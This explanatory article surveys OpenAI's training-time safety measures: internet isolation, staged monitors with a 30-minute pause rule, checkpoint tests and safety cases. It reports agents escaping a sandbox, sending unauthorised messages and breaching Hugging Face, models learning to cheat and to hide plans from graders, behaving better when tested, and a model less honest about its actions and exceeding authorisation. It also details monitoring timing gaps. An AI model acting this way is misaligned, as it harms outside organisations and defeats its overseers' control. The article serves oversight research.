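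Training offline limits what a model can learn, since stored pages cannot reproduce everything a live website does. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluation. It plans to restore broader access once its safeguards justify it, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company has not said what improvements would be enough.

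Physical separation would be stricter. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler objects that it would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and doubts the extra security would be worth it. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted in the same article accepts that sandboxing is harder than outsiders suppose but thinks the problem can be solved.

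### Monitors with a rule for stopping

When isolation fails, someone has to notice and stop the model. OpenAI's monitoring works in stages:

1. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they flag something, other models examine the reasoning and the tool use.
3. Investigating agents can read the full transcript to understand a sequence of actions.
4. A likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams.
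5. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The early stages exist because real breaches are rare. In a run with a million attempts a day, ten of which involve a break-out, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless attempt in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. If the later stages cleared 99% of those, people would have about ten false alarms a day to review.

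OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had used its investigation to get better at recognising such behaviour. The September break-out is better evidence because nobody had seen it before. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

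OpenAI's "Control Room" can halt further output from a research model within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家, and does not depend on each experiment having its own shutdown mechanism. Deciding to give that command takes longer. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the first signs of a problem, so with another 30 minutes for review, a model could act for about an hour before anyone has to stop it. Stopping the model within an hour would have been soon enough in July, but it would be too late for an agent whose first bad action deletes the only copy of a database.

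Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output. It also relies partly on models writing out their plans in their reasoning. If a grader penalised bad plans, training could teach a model to leave them out and cheat anyway. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep the reasoning hidden from automated graders but visible to the monitors.

### Smaller runs first, then tests at set points

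A small trial run limits what a bad version can do and gives the developer a chance to fix the training tasks before using them in a larger run. OpenAI used its smaller runs in August to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards, but it has not published a comparison of how well small runs predict large ones. In Anthropic's experiment, misbehaviour jumped when the model learned to cheat, so a smaller model that never discovered the cheat could pass every test even though a larger model trained on the same tasks would fail some.

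The developer therefore also has to test checkpoints during the large run. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the companies' policies typically provide for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment, with conditions for halting. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled.

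Testing a model only when its total training computing power doubles leaves long gaps between tests. If the tests come at 25%, 50% and 100% of the final total, a model that starts to cheat at 55% trains for almost half the run before the next test. Reinforcement learning could also go untested. If the model has just passed a test at the end of its training on text, and reinforcement learning then adds 30% to the total, the total never doubles, so no further test is required.

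The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to lighter evaluations at suitable points in a model's life, which they can define by time, stage of development or the tools the model can use, as well as by computing power. A company could therefore require a test when a model in training first gets a web browser, but it could also choose points that leave wide gaps between tests.

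Tests at intermediate points in training can reveal problems if they measure the relevant behaviour. Anthropic's researchers could see the change because they were testing for broader misbehaviour throughout the run. OpenAI's records showed unauthorised messages becoming more frequent, but the company calculated the rate only after the July attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports that when staff began using a model built for long tasks, they saw failures that the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

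A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often this happens and blocking further progress if the rate reaches a set level.

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI hopes to retrain the same base model, a form of rollback that would discard the later training but keep the earlier, more expensive part.

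### A written case before a run continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them to decide whether to develop an AI system, including whether to train it, and whether to deploy it. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

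The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what such a case would have to cover:

- People and AI agents have checked the training tasks for ways to cheat, and the graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- The isolation has withstood repeated attacks, including attacks on every service that the model can touch.
- Live monitors catch most harmful actions and can pause a run automatically.
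- The software stores the agents' transcripts where nobody, including an agent, can alter them.

To write a safety case, a developer has to state what the safety of a run depends on. A case for OpenAI's runs in May would have had to claim that agents could neither reach the internet nor contact one another. The observations in late May contradicted both claims. If permission to continue had depended on those claims, the team that saw the activity would have had clear grounds for stopping the run weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

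This is an argument from hindsight, and nobody has yet published a comparison of training runs with and without safety cases. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds significant limitations in earlier work on safety cases for AI. OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use of the model.

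### Cost, pace and who makes the judgement

OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research but gives no total. Experts consulted by Fortune estimate that the computing needed to investigate the July attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). A developer has to weigh these costs against harm to outsiders who never agreed to the experiment. NDTV reports that by late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

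A company that slows down also gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements delay releases but says they let it proceed with more confidence. Thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which he thought was ahead at the time, should respond to OpenAI's restraint by holding back its own next large models unless a rival caught up. That would reduce the disadvantage of pausing, but only while every close competitor did the same.

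The objection about self-assessment is harder to answer. OpenAI writes the safety case, runs most of the tests and decides whether training may continue. It replies that an internal advisory group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both belong to the same organisation, and the evidence that the monitors worked in September also comes from OpenAI.

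Outside reviewers can find problems that a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Thezvi was unsure whether OpenAI's proposed safety cases would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would be far better than existing practice. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, though the three companies would then help write the rules for their own training runs.
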